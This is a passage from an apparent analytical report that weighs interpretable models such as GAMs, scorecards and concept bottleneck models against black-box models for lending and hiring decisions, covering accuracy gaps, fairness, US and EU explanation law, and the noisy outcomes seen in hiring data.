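Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restricts the many-good-models argument to noisy outcomes. Identifying a chair in a photograph is not noisy, and on such tasks, including most work with images and language, complex networks are far more accurate than simple models. A CBM for loan files does both kinds of work. Its g needs a complex network to recognise from a letter that someone has cleared a debt, while its f is a simple model that predicts a noisy outcome, repayment, from such facts. The argument therefore suggests that a simple f should lose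 little accuracy. It doesn't show that g identifies the concepts correctly or that the list of concepts is complete, and errors in g and missing concepts were often the larger causes of accuracy loss on the image tasks described earlier.

Interpretable models can lose some accuracy even on ordinary tables. Selbæk and Hammer consider the small gap between their black boxes and their additive model a real drawback. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models also took significantly longer to train. For a bank making thousands of decisions a year, the extra training time is probably a minor expense.

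### Auditing a complex model instead

A regulator who distrusts a lender's black-box model could demand a simple model or audit the complex one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) works out when each is better. In the paper's model, the regulator can follow only a few variables. She can restrict the lender to a weighted sum of those variables and fully control that sum. Or she can let the lender use any model, as long as a linear summary of its predictions, based on a few variables, has the weights she wants.

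Let a(x) be the prediction that the lender would like to use and r(x) the one that the regulator would like. If they disagree about the right prediction, auditing is better for the regulator when

min over β of E[(a(x) − r(x) − β·x_S)²] < min over β of E[(r(x) − β·x_S)²]

where E is the average over applicants and β is a set of weights. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the audit can't detect. The right side is the accuracy that the regulator gives up by accepting a simple version of her own ideal model. When the two parties want nearly the same thing and the ideal model is complex, the left side is small and the right side is large, so a demand for full transparency makes both of them worse off. Transparency wins if the interests are far apart in ways that a few variables can't capture, or if a simple model is nearly ideal anyway.

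The audit has to examine the right variables. Blattner and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose algorithm uses degrees and gaps in the CV. An audit of only how the algorithm treats degrees would leave the manager free to penalise gaps, which are related to gender. They therefore recommend auditing the variables that best reveal the disagreement rather than those that best summarise the model.

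The test used about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables to predict whether people would repay a new credit card. The complex model was a set of boosted trees, and the simple one was linear with five variables. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other applicants. The last column gives the difference in approval rates when the lender approves everyone with a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 percent.

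| Lender's model | Mean squared error | Approval gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 0.0934 | 4.5 |
| Simple, five variables | 0.1103 | 1.8 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.1025 | 0.9 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.1031 | about 0 |

Predicting the average repayment rate for everyone would give an error of about 0.130. Relative to that baseline, the simple model loses nearly half of the complex model's improvement, and the complex model under a targeted audit loses about a quarter. The audited model is also fairer than the simple one. In a second test, the regulator cared only about losses in a simulated downturn. The audited complex model had an error of 0.156 in the downturn, compared with 0.175 for the simple model the regulator preferred.

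These results are good evidence against requiring very small models, but weaker evidence against interpretable models in general. A logistic regression on all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for the boosted trees, so most of the simple model's loss came from using only five variables. A regression on a single commercial credit score also did better than the five-variable model, with an error of 0.1031. Blattner and colleagues report the same pattern with 10 and 20 variables, though an applicant can check a scorecard with more than 20. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman in 2001 that all his models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data. Rudin treats his experience as typical of lending.

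The audit shows the regulator how the model treats applicants on average, but it gives a refused applicant nothing she can use to dispute her own case. It also finds only the disagreements that the regulator has thought to look for. A regulator worried about racial disparities may reasonably prefer the audited black box, but it is no substitute where transparency is meant to let individuals contest decisions.

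### How simplifying can harm a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can itself create unfairness, although supporters of interpretable models often expect them to be fairer because people can inspect them. The proof assumes that applicants who match on all other facts have equal merit whatever their group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the facts that go with high merit.

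The following example adapts one of theirs to lending. Each group has 100 people, and only those with both a stable income and savings will repay.

| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Income and savings | 64 | 4 |
| Income only | 16 | 16 |
| Savings only | 16 | 16 |
| Neither | 4 | 64 |

A simple model uses only income. It identifies 100 people with a stable income, 80 from the advantaged group and 20 from the disadvantaged group. If the bank has money for 50 loans and picks borrowers from these 100 at random, it lends on average to 40 advantaged and 10 disadvantaged people, and 34 repay.

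A more complex rule increases both repayments and loans to disadvantaged people. The bank first lends to the 4 disadvantaged people who have both income and savings, then picks 46 at random from the remaining 96 with a stable income. On average, 11.7 disadvantaged people get loans and 34.7 borrowers repay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement always exists for the kind of simple model they study, so such a model never gives the best balance between efficiency and equity.

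Simplifying also gives the bank a reason to discriminate. Among people with a stable income, 80 percent of the advantaged group would repay, but only 20 percent of the disadvantaged group would. A bank that ignores savings can therefore raise repayments from 34 to 40 by lending only to the advantaged group. If the bank considered savings, knowing an applicant's group would not help it predict repayment. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial differences in callbacks grew after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records.

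The theorem doesn't show that a bank's black box would be fairer than its simple model. In the example, the most accurate rule lends only to people with both income and savings, so at most 4 of the 50 loans go to the disadvantaged group, compared with 10 under the simple rule. The rule that improved both accuracy and fairness explicitly gave priority to disadvantaged people, which the law may forbid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge both points.

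Their definition of "simple" is also narrower than "interpretable". It covers models that sort applicants into cells and give everyone in a cell the same score, as a short decision tree does, but not weighted sums of graded scores. A hard CBM with four yes-or-no concepts fits the definition because it sorts everyone into one of 16 cells. The more general version of the theorem appears to cover this CBM if each cell's score is the average outcome of the people in it.

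Rudin and colleagues reply that a trade-off is expected when simplifying a function that is already fixed, but that real lenders predict noisy outcomes and have no such function to start from. This is a fair point about the likely size of the loss, but a model can still lose accuracy by leaving out relevant information. If savings help predict repayment and the model has no concept for them, applicants whose case rests on their savings cannot have them counted.

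The same thing can happen even when the average accuracy loss is small. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants have short credit histories, and most of the evidence in their favour is in letters that none of the model's concepts cover.

| Applicants | Black-box errors | Bottleneck errors | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 with long histories | 1,350 (15.0%) | 1,395 (15.5%) | 45 |
| 1,000 with short histories | 150 (15.0%) | 255 (25.5%) | 105 |
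| All 10,000 | 1,500 (15.0%) | 1,650 (16.5%) | 150 |

The gap still averages 1.5 points, but it is 0.5 points for 90 percent of applicants and 10.5 points for the other 10 percent, who bear 70 percent of the accuracy loss.

### Whether accuracy should come first

Some people would choose a model by accuracy alone. On this view, a well-tested model that makes fewer mistakes serves applicants better than a clear account of a wrong decision, just as patients take medicines that have passed trials without knowing how they work. Selbæk and Hammer partly support this view, concluding that a black box with explanations added keeps its accuracy and still shows most of what an interpretable model would. But they note that an explanation spread over forty features could score well on their test and be useless to a practitioner.

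An interpretable model doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently more explainable.

The comparison with medicine fails for refusals, because a bank observes repayment only for the people it approved. Its accuracy figures are therefore least reliable for wrongful refusals, which are the errors that applicants contest. To rely on validation alone, a bank would have to approve a random sample of the people its model rejects and see how many repay. Without such a test, appeals are one of the few ways it can discover these mistakes.

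It is less certain how well people would use that opportunity. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' experiments left most of the wrong concepts unchanged. But they had no personal stake in the result and no documents to consult, so a refused applicant might do considerably better.

### A break-even calculation

The bank's errors divide as follows.

| | Black box | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 730 | 800 |
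| Wrongful approvals | 770 | 850 |
| All errors | 1,500 | 1,650 |

Suppose 30 percent of wrongly refused applicants contest the decision, which is 219 people under the black box and 240 under the bottleneck. Suppose also that reviewers of the black-box refusals, who have little information to work with, correct 10 percent of the contested cases, or about 22. That leaves 1,478 errors. To reach the same total, reviewers of the bottleneck's refusals must correct 172 of the 240 contested cases, or 72 percent.

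Other assumptions give very different answers. Let q be the share of wrongly refused people who contest, and w the harm of a wrongful approval relative to a wrongful refusal. The bottleneck breaks even when its reviewers fix at least this share of contested wrongful refusals:

(70 + 80w) / 800q + 0.1 × 730 / 800

The bottleneck model makes 70 more wrongful refusals and 80 more wrongful approvals than the black box. The last term, about 9 percent, accounts for the errors that the black box's reviewers correct.

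| Share who contest | Refusal five times worse | Refusal twice as bad | Equally bad | Approval twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 63% | 78% | impossible | impossible |
| 30% | 45% | 55% | 72% | impossible |
| 50% | 31% | 37% | 47% | 67% |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad and fewer than 21 percent of people contest, even perfect review can't make up the difference. Judged by its own accounts, a bank will often belong near the right of the table, because a default usually costs more than the interest on a good loan. If a wrongful approval is five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, reviewers would have to fix 68 percent of wrongful refusals even if every wrongly refused person contested. The left of the table fits better for an applicant who loses a home over a refusal. Accuracy tests can't settle which column to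 use, because the choice depends on whose losses count.

The result also depends on how well people can contest the black box's decisions. A loan officer can reread the whole file without knowing why the model refused the loan. If this review fixes 40 percent of contested black-box refusals instead of 10 percent, reviewers of the bottleneck model must fix 99 percent of its contested refusals to make up for its lower accuracy. A bank should therefore measure both rates, since only the difference between them is a benefit of verifiability.

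Some applicants whom the model rightly refused will also contest. Suppose the bottleneck model rightly refuses 2,000 people, 600 of them contest, and reviewers wrongly overturn 5 percent of those 600 refusals, adding 30 errors. If the black box's reviewers make no such mistakes, the break-even rate rises from 72 to 84 percent.

Two things could make the requirement achievable. First, if every successful appeal led the bank to one more wrongly refused person who had not complained, the share reviewers need to fix would fall from 72 to 36 percent. A readable model makes this more likely, because the same faulty concept score may appear in many files. Second, if the accuracy gap shrank from 150 extra errors to 50, with wrongful refusals still at 800, reviewers would need to fix only 30 percent. Improving the concepts may therefore be a better investment than improving the appeals process.

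### Legal duties and benefits that can be traded

The calculation treats verifiability as a benefit that the bank can weigh against errors, but a legal duty can't be traded off this way. If the law entitles every refused applicant to the actual reasons, the bank must first rule out any model that can't supply them, and then choose the most accurate of the rest. Complying then means accepting the 150 errors, which may be a reason to change the law but don't entitle the bank to ignore it.

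Once a duty has ruled out the black box, the bank is choosing between the bottleneck model and the other lawful options, such as a scorecard or decisions by loan officers. The bottleneck model may be more accurate than either of these, and comparing it with the black box no longer helps the bank decide.

Whether a model complies depends on exactly what the law requires an explanation to include, and laws are often vague. Rudin points out that European rules on automated decisions leave it unclear whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. If a law requires only the main reasons for a decision, a bank might be able to use a hybrid model whose side channel rarely changes the outcome, and so recover some of the lost accuracy. That model would not comply with a law that requires every reason.

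A limit on the harm to any one group is also a constraint. If the bank may not let any group's error rate exceed 20 percent, the bottleneck breaks that limit for applicants with short credit histories, regardless of the result of the average break-even calculation. The bank could add concepts for the evidence in their letters, or send those 1,000 applications to loan officers. If the officers were as accurate as the black box on those applications, the only extra errors would be the 45 that the bottleneck makes on the other 9,000.

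## Lending: reasons for refusal and the cost of an interpretable model

Lenders in the United States and the European Union may use a black-box model, but they must explain refusals, which is harder to do correctly with such a model. On ordinary tables of loan data, a good interpretable model often gives up little accuracy. In two comparisons, a generalized additive model (GAM) did at least as well as boosted trees, although in one of them it earned 0.14 to 0.21 percentage points a year less than a neural network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is worth considering mainly when the evidence is in bank transactions or letters.

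### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

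Under section 1002.9(b) of Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In a circular reprinted by Compliance Alliance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, warned that vague or overly broad reasons break the law and that lenders must accurately describe the factors they scored. The CFPB can withdraw the circular, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it is in the regulation.

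The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare each part of the applicant's score with the average for people who only just qualified. The table applies this method to the loan applicant from the first example, using invented averages.

| Concept | Applicant's contribution | Average for people just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
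| Stable income | +1.80 | +1.50 | +0.30 |
| High existing debt | −2.40 | −1.80 | −0.60 |
| Recent missed payment | −0.25 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Three months' savings | +0.40 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.45 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The bank would give high debt as the first reason and low savings as the second, even though her savings raised her total. It would leave out missed payments, which lowered her total slightly less than they lowered the totals of people who were barely approved.

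The same subtraction works for a scorecard or a GAM. With a black box, the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, usually with SHAP, and a poor estimate can lead the lender to give the wrong reason for a refusal. A CBM can also produce the wrong reason if its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name, even though its arithmetic looks correct.

Regulation B requires a bank to give only the principal reasons for a refusal, so a bank using a hybrid CBM could comply unless the side channel caused the refusal. In that case, the bank would have no specific reason to give. It could detect these cases by rerunning each refused application without the side channel, and then send them to a loan officer.

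### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

A lender can also break the law without intending to discriminate, if a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate justification. Regulation B had recognised this kind of claim, known as disparate impact, since 1977 under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, 2026, removed the test from the regulation.

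The CFPB argues that ECOA's text lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under other laws, and that earlier regulators relied only on the legislative history. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows these claims.

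The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, though the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped enforcing disparate impact claims too, as Berry reported in August (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the CFPB's rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

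Lenders still have legal reasons to measure disparities. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the CFPB's rule does not change that, so mortgage lenders can still face those claims. States can also adopt their own rules, as New Jersey has. In September, Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the association had asked a federal court to strike the rule down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

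Lenders must still explain refusals. The April rule amended the provisions on disparate impact, on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it did not amend the section on reasons for refusal.

### Explanations in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A credit agency therefore can't avoid the restrictions by leaving the formal refusal to the lender.

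In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court described what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

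By that standard, a list of concept weights is not necessarily a good explanation, because it is also a formula. A bank using the loan table could tell the applicant that a full savings score would have got her approved. A bank with a black box could rerun the model with higher savings and make a similar, equally true statement. Rerunning the model is harder when the input is a letter, because the bank must first decide what a different letter would have said.

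A short list of concepts that an applicant can dispute is also more useful in the EU than in the United States. Where the GDPR permits an automated decision under a contract or with the applicant's consent, it gives the applicant the right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. The American rule, Regulation B, requires reasons but gives no right to a new decision.

De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso note in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. The category covers models that assess individuals, but not those used to detect fraud or to lend to companies. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records, and make human oversight possible. Article 86 entitles a person affected by a significant decision to a clear explanation of the system's role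 and the decision's main elements, but the Act does not require the model to be interpretable.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as credit scoring, until December 2027 at the latest. Lenders can find the date that applies in the current text of the Act. The GDPR rulings apply regardless of the date.

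### The price in money

Differences in accuracy are hard to translate into profits, but a simulation on European company credit measured the financial effect directly. It used one-year exposures supplied by a large trade credit insurer. Each model was trained on 2019 data and then used to decide which credit to grant in the following years. The simulated lender invested €100 in every proposal the model rated safe enough. It charged interest to cover its funding costs and the predicted default risk, plus a commercial margin of 0.5 percent. When a borrower defaulted, the lender lost 45 percent of what it was owed.

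A neural network was the most profitable model, and two GAMs were the best interpretable ones. The last column shows the difference in euros for a lender with €500 million in such loans.

| Interpretable model | Annual return below the neural network's | Cost on €500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best GAM | 14 to 21 basis points | €0.70 to €1.05 million |
| Logistic regression | about 25 to 30 basis points | €1.25 to €1.50 million |

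These amounts are large compared with the commercial margin, which would be €2.5 million a year on the same loans. A lender using the GAM would lose 28 to 42 percent of that margin. If the average loan is €50,000, the loss is €70 to €105 per loan per year, which the lender can compare with the cost of validating a neural network, explaining its refusals and handling complaints.

The gap disappeared when the comparison left out neural networks, so a lender that would otherwise use boosted trees would have lost nothing by choosing a GAM. The gap also depended on how much risk the lender accepted. The lender earned the most with a GAM at the strictest cut-off compared, and with the neural network only when it approved riskier borrowers.

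AUC did not predict returns. XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method, had the highest AUC in all three test years, while the neural network had one of the lowest. A likely reason is that a default loses much more than a good loan earns. At a predicted default risk of 1 percent, a repaid loan earns €1.50 per €100 and a default loses about €47.50, so one default cancels the profit on about 32 good loans. Returns depend heavily on a few risky loans near the cut-off, whereas AUC also depends on how well a model ranks applicants the lender would never approve.

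The simulation may favour models that exaggerate default risk. It charges more interest when predicted risk is higher and assumes that borrowers always accept the rate, so exaggerating risk can increase earnings on each loan, although a cap on the risk premium limits this. The results also come from a single dataset, and the test years include the pandemic. A consumer lender should repeat the exercise on its own loans, because the AI Act's scoring category does not cover company credit and companies supply different information from consumers.

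### How the gap varies between loan books

Three other studies measured the gap in AUC. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) used loans from LendingClub, a US platform on which individuals lent to one another. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used Taiwanese credit card accounts and an East African household survey that records whether people have a bank account, not whether they repay loans.

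| Data | Logistic regression | GAM | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 (XGBoost) |
| Digital lender | 0.734 | not tested | 0.792 (neural network) |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | not tested | 0.775 (XGBoost) |
| East African survey | 0.854 | not tested | 0.873 (XGBoost) |

Logistic regression trails by almost nothing on LendingClub and by nearly 0.06 on two of the other datasets. The 0.058 gap at the digital lender is about a fifth of the neural network's margin over chance. A GAM might close part of that gap, since it can fit a curve where logistic regression fits a straight line, but only the LendingClub comparison included one. The GAM performed best there, although Schwartz and colleagues did not tune the models extensively, and XGBoost might have done better with more tuning.

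Schwartz and colleagues also show that a readable model may need only a few variables. They used SHAP to rank LendingClub's 87 variables by their influence on XGBoost, then trained GAMs on the highest-ranked ones. Performance stopped improving noticeably after ten variables. This approach avoids the usual objection to post-hoc explanations, because SHAP only helps to choose the variables and the GAM's own curves explain the decisions.

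Adding terms for pairs of variables made the GAM harder to believe. One term implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. Nine pair terms improved the F1 score by at most 0.4 percent, so a lender could reasonably leave them out.

### Constraining the direction of each effect

A lender can also keep its boosted trees and restrict them. A monotonicity constraint makes the predicted risk move in only one direction as a variable rises. For example, more debt can never lower an applicant's predicted risk if everything else stays the same. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained boosted trees with and without such constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries. The price of the constraints is the relative loss in AUC:

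price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

The last column of the table shows the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise). A higher score is worse. All figures are averages over the three libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained variables | AUC lost | Rise in Brier score |
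|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer loans) | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| LendingClub | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce AUC on large datasets but lower it by 2 to 3 percent on smaller ones with many constraints. Only the Polish data support the finding for smaller datasets. The German dataset is much smaller, and constraints barely reduced AUC there, though its test set of 300 people is too small for a precise estimate. The two largest datasets also have the fewest variables, so their small losses may be due as much to their simplicity as to their size. A large lender with hundreds of variables can't assume that its AUC would fall by only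 0.2 percent.

AUC is not enough to judge a lending model because it measures only ranking. Lenders also use the predicted probabilities to set interest rates and reserves, and in the Polish result the constraints damaged those probabilities far more than the ranking.

Even so, constraining boosted trees can sacrifice much less accuracy than replacing them. On the Taiwanese data, the constraints lowered AUC by less than 0.01, whereas Kanziga and colleagues' logistic regression scored 0.056 below XGBoost. The constraints also guarantee that an applicant who follows the advice to reduce her debt can't raise her predicted risk by doing so.

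A constrained ensemble is still not fully readable. The constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, which can depend on every other variable. Boosted trees add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each of which may use several variables, so an applicant could not look up the effect of debt on a single curve. Paying off €5,000 might lower one person's predicted risk by 4 points and leave another's unchanged. Variables without a constraint can still move the score in either direction. The lender would again need a method such as SHAP to choose the principal reasons for a refusal.

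### Individual scores that move towards the average

Constraining a model can change what individual borrowers pay even when its average performance barely changes. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso describe a comparison of XGBoost with and without constraints on LendingClub data. The constrained version was slightly less accurate, differing only in the second decimal place, and relied on largely the same main variables. But it pulled individual scores towards the average, lowering high predicted risks and raising low ones.

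Predicted risk rose for some young, high-income borrowers whom the unconstrained model had rated as safe. It fell more for some borrowers who later defaulted than for borrowers who repaid. If the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, safe borrowers pay more and help subsidise risky ones.

AUC can stay the same even when prices change, because it depends only on how applicants are ranked. Suppose a model raises one applicant's predicted risk from 4 to 6 percent, lowers another's from 30 to 25 percent, and compresses all the other scores in the same way. Every price changes, but the ranking does not. A lender that adopts constraints should therefore compare the two sets of scores person by person and check which groups end up paying more.

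### Unequal approval rates

A less accurate model can be the fairer one, even before anyone tries to remove bias. Alcarva measured the disparate-impact ratio, the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of other applicants. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the more accurate neural network, so logistic regression came closer to approving both groups at the same rate.

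Neither ratio is good. The logistic regression model used no sensitive attributes and anyone could read its weights, but its ratio was far below 0.8, the warning level in US employment guidelines. Other variables in an application can stand in for ethnicity or social background, as career breaks did for gender in the earlier hiring example.

Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84 and still left an AUC of 0.765, better than the ordinary logistic regression on both measures. A lender subject to a disparate-impact rule might have to consider such a model as a less discriminatory alternative. But training it requires data on applicants' group membership, which is close to the race-conscious choice that the mortgage bankers object to in New Jersey. The lender would need legal advice before using it, and should debias the interpretable model in the same way before comparing the two.

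### Applicants with thin credit files

Simple models may do worst for applicants with a "thin file", a credit history too short for a conventional score. Kanziga and colleagues identified a comparable group in the East African survey, based on low education, no mobile phone and no formal job. In this group, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.782 and XGBoost 0.856. The gap of 0.074 is about four times the gap for the whole survey.

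The evidence is weak for two reasons. Only about 37 of the 1,559 people in the test group had a bank account, so the margins of error are wide (0.700 to 0.852 for logistic regression and 0.785 to 0.923 for XGBoost). Having an account also depends partly on whether there is a bank branch nearby, which is a poor guide to whether someone would repay a loan. Kanziga and colleagues present the result as evidence about whom lenders would consider at all, not about defaults.

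They also tested a hybrid that adds a correction from boosted trees to a logistic regression scorecard:

hybrid prediction = scorecard's probability + weight × trees' correction

The weight is larger when the scorecard is less certain. The hybrid reached 0.840 for applicants with thin credit files, recovering most of the gap. Its correction works like the residual in a hybrid concept bottleneck model.

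The researchers then examined whose predictions depend most on the unreadable correction. For each person, they calculated the scorecard's share of the prediction, p / (p + |correction|), where p is the scorecard's probability and the correction includes its weight. They call a prediction machine-learning-driven when this share is below 0.7. Predictions were machine-learning-driven for 66 percent of rural people, compared with 48 percent of urban people, and for 68 percent of people with primary education or less, compared with 36 percent of those with more. The researchers found no difference between men and women.

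If the same pattern held in lending, the applicants with the least experience of banks would get the least reliable reasons for refusal. But the measure exaggerates the problem for anyone with a low predicted probability. A correction of 3 percentage points gives the scorecard a 95 percent share when p is 60 percent, but 63 percent when p is 5 percent. Rural and less educated people were less likely to have accounts, so the formula itself produces some of the difference between groups. A lender would learn more by removing the correction and counting how many decisions change in each group.

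### When a concept layer is worth adding

A CBM adds nothing when a lender's data already consists of named columns. The lender should start with a scorecard or a GAM, and consider constrained trees if those lose too much accuracy.

Applicants with thin credit files may have few such columns but a long record of bank transactions. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a model can summarise a year of account activity as average income, variation in income, regular commitments, overdrafts and the money left after essential spending. A model that favours fixed salaries might rate a self-employed applicant with uneven earnings as risky, but her account could show that she keeps a reserve and pays every bill on time.

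Most of these summaries, such as the number of overdrafts, need only arithmetic. Recognising what each transaction is for is harder, because a bank statement may give only a name and an amount. A sensible design would therefore use a trained model to label each transaction as wages, rent, debt repayment and so on, then calculate the totals by ordinary rules and pass them to a scorecard.

Suppose an applicant earns €1,800 a month from her main job and €600 from weekend work, and repays €720 of debt. If the model labels the weekend pay as transfers from a friend, her repayments appear to take up 40 percent of her income instead of 30 percent. She can find the error by reading the labelled transactions and prove it with a payslip, which is easier than disputing a score of 0.4 for "stable income". Leakage is also more limited, because the scorecard receives sums of labelled payments instead of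 a graded score that could encode anything in the file.

The case for a learned concept layer is strongest when applications include free text. A letter may explain that an applicant missed two payments while in hospital, or that she starts a better-paid job next month, and no simple rule can reliably extract such facts. The concepts should be claims that a document could confirm or disprove, such as "missed payments coincided with illness", rather than topics such as "health". In the United States, they should also be specific enough to print as reasons for refusal. Regulation B's sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which would make a better concept than "financial weakness".

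No published study seems to have tested a CBM on real loan files, so a lender has to test for itself whether the text is worth using. It can train three models: a GAM on the tabular data alone, the same GAM with concepts from the text added, and a black box given all the data. If their AUCs were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.77, the concepts would have captured two-thirds of the black box's gain over the first GAM. If the black box also scored 0.74, the text would probably add nothing useful, and the lender could leave out the concept layer. The lender should compare returns as well as AUC, and check the results for thin-file applicants separately.

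## Hiring: job-related criteria and noisy measures of success

Most employers can't tell whether a readable hiring model is one percentage point less accurate than a black box. They see job performance only for the people they hire, they hire too few people, and supervisors disagree about who is doing well. A gap that small is a poor reason to choose one model over the other. A US employer may also have to show that its criteria relate to the job, which is easier when people can read them. Hardly any research compares the two kinds of model on real hiring outcomes, so the best evidence on named criteria comes from interviews conducted by people.

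### Outcomes only for the people a firm hired

A firm never learns how rejected candidates would have performed, just as a bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives an example of how this can mislead a model. A manager who feels threatened by very competent women hires women only if they interview badly. Interview performance isn't in the data, so a model trained on his hires could predict that women perform worse.

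In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways. They studied applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. Their standard model was a logistic regression that sets many of its weights to zero, so it is closer in form to a scorecard than to a neural network.

1. They looked only at people the firm had interviewed. Those with high model scores were much more likely to be hired, while recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with the result.
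2. They reweighted the interviewed applicants to resemble the whole pool. On this estimate, the firm would eventually hire 32 percent of the people the model chose to interview, compared with 10 percent of those recruiters chose.
3. They used the fact that the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If strict recruiters could spot strengths that a CV doesn't show, the people they passed should have done better than those passed by lenient recruiters. They did no better.

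The 22-point lead over recruiters is probably much larger than any accuracy lost by using a linear model, though the study did not test a more complex model of the same kind. "Success" here means receiving and accepting an offer, which depends on the firm's own interviewers. Among a small group of hires, the model's scores also seemed to track later performance ratings and promotions better than the scores of a model trained to imitate recruiters.

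Performance ratings are noisy too. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a correlation of 0.65 between two supervisors' ratings of the same person, or 0.57 for managers. Suppose a firm labels the better-rated half of its staff "good" and the rest "poor". If ratings follow a bell curve and whatever supervisors agree on is true performance, a model that predicted everyone's true performance perfectly would match one supervisor's labels only about 80 percent of the time.

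The real ceiling may be lower. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, cite research in which only 20 to 30 percent of the variation in ratings comes from the person being rated. The rest comes from factors such as the supervisor's leniency. If the person accounts for 25 percent, the perfect model would match 67 percent of the labels. Foster and colleagues add that even the part attributed to the person can include prejudices that supervisors have in common, so a model could raise its measured accuracy by learning them.

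### A confidence interval for 200 hires

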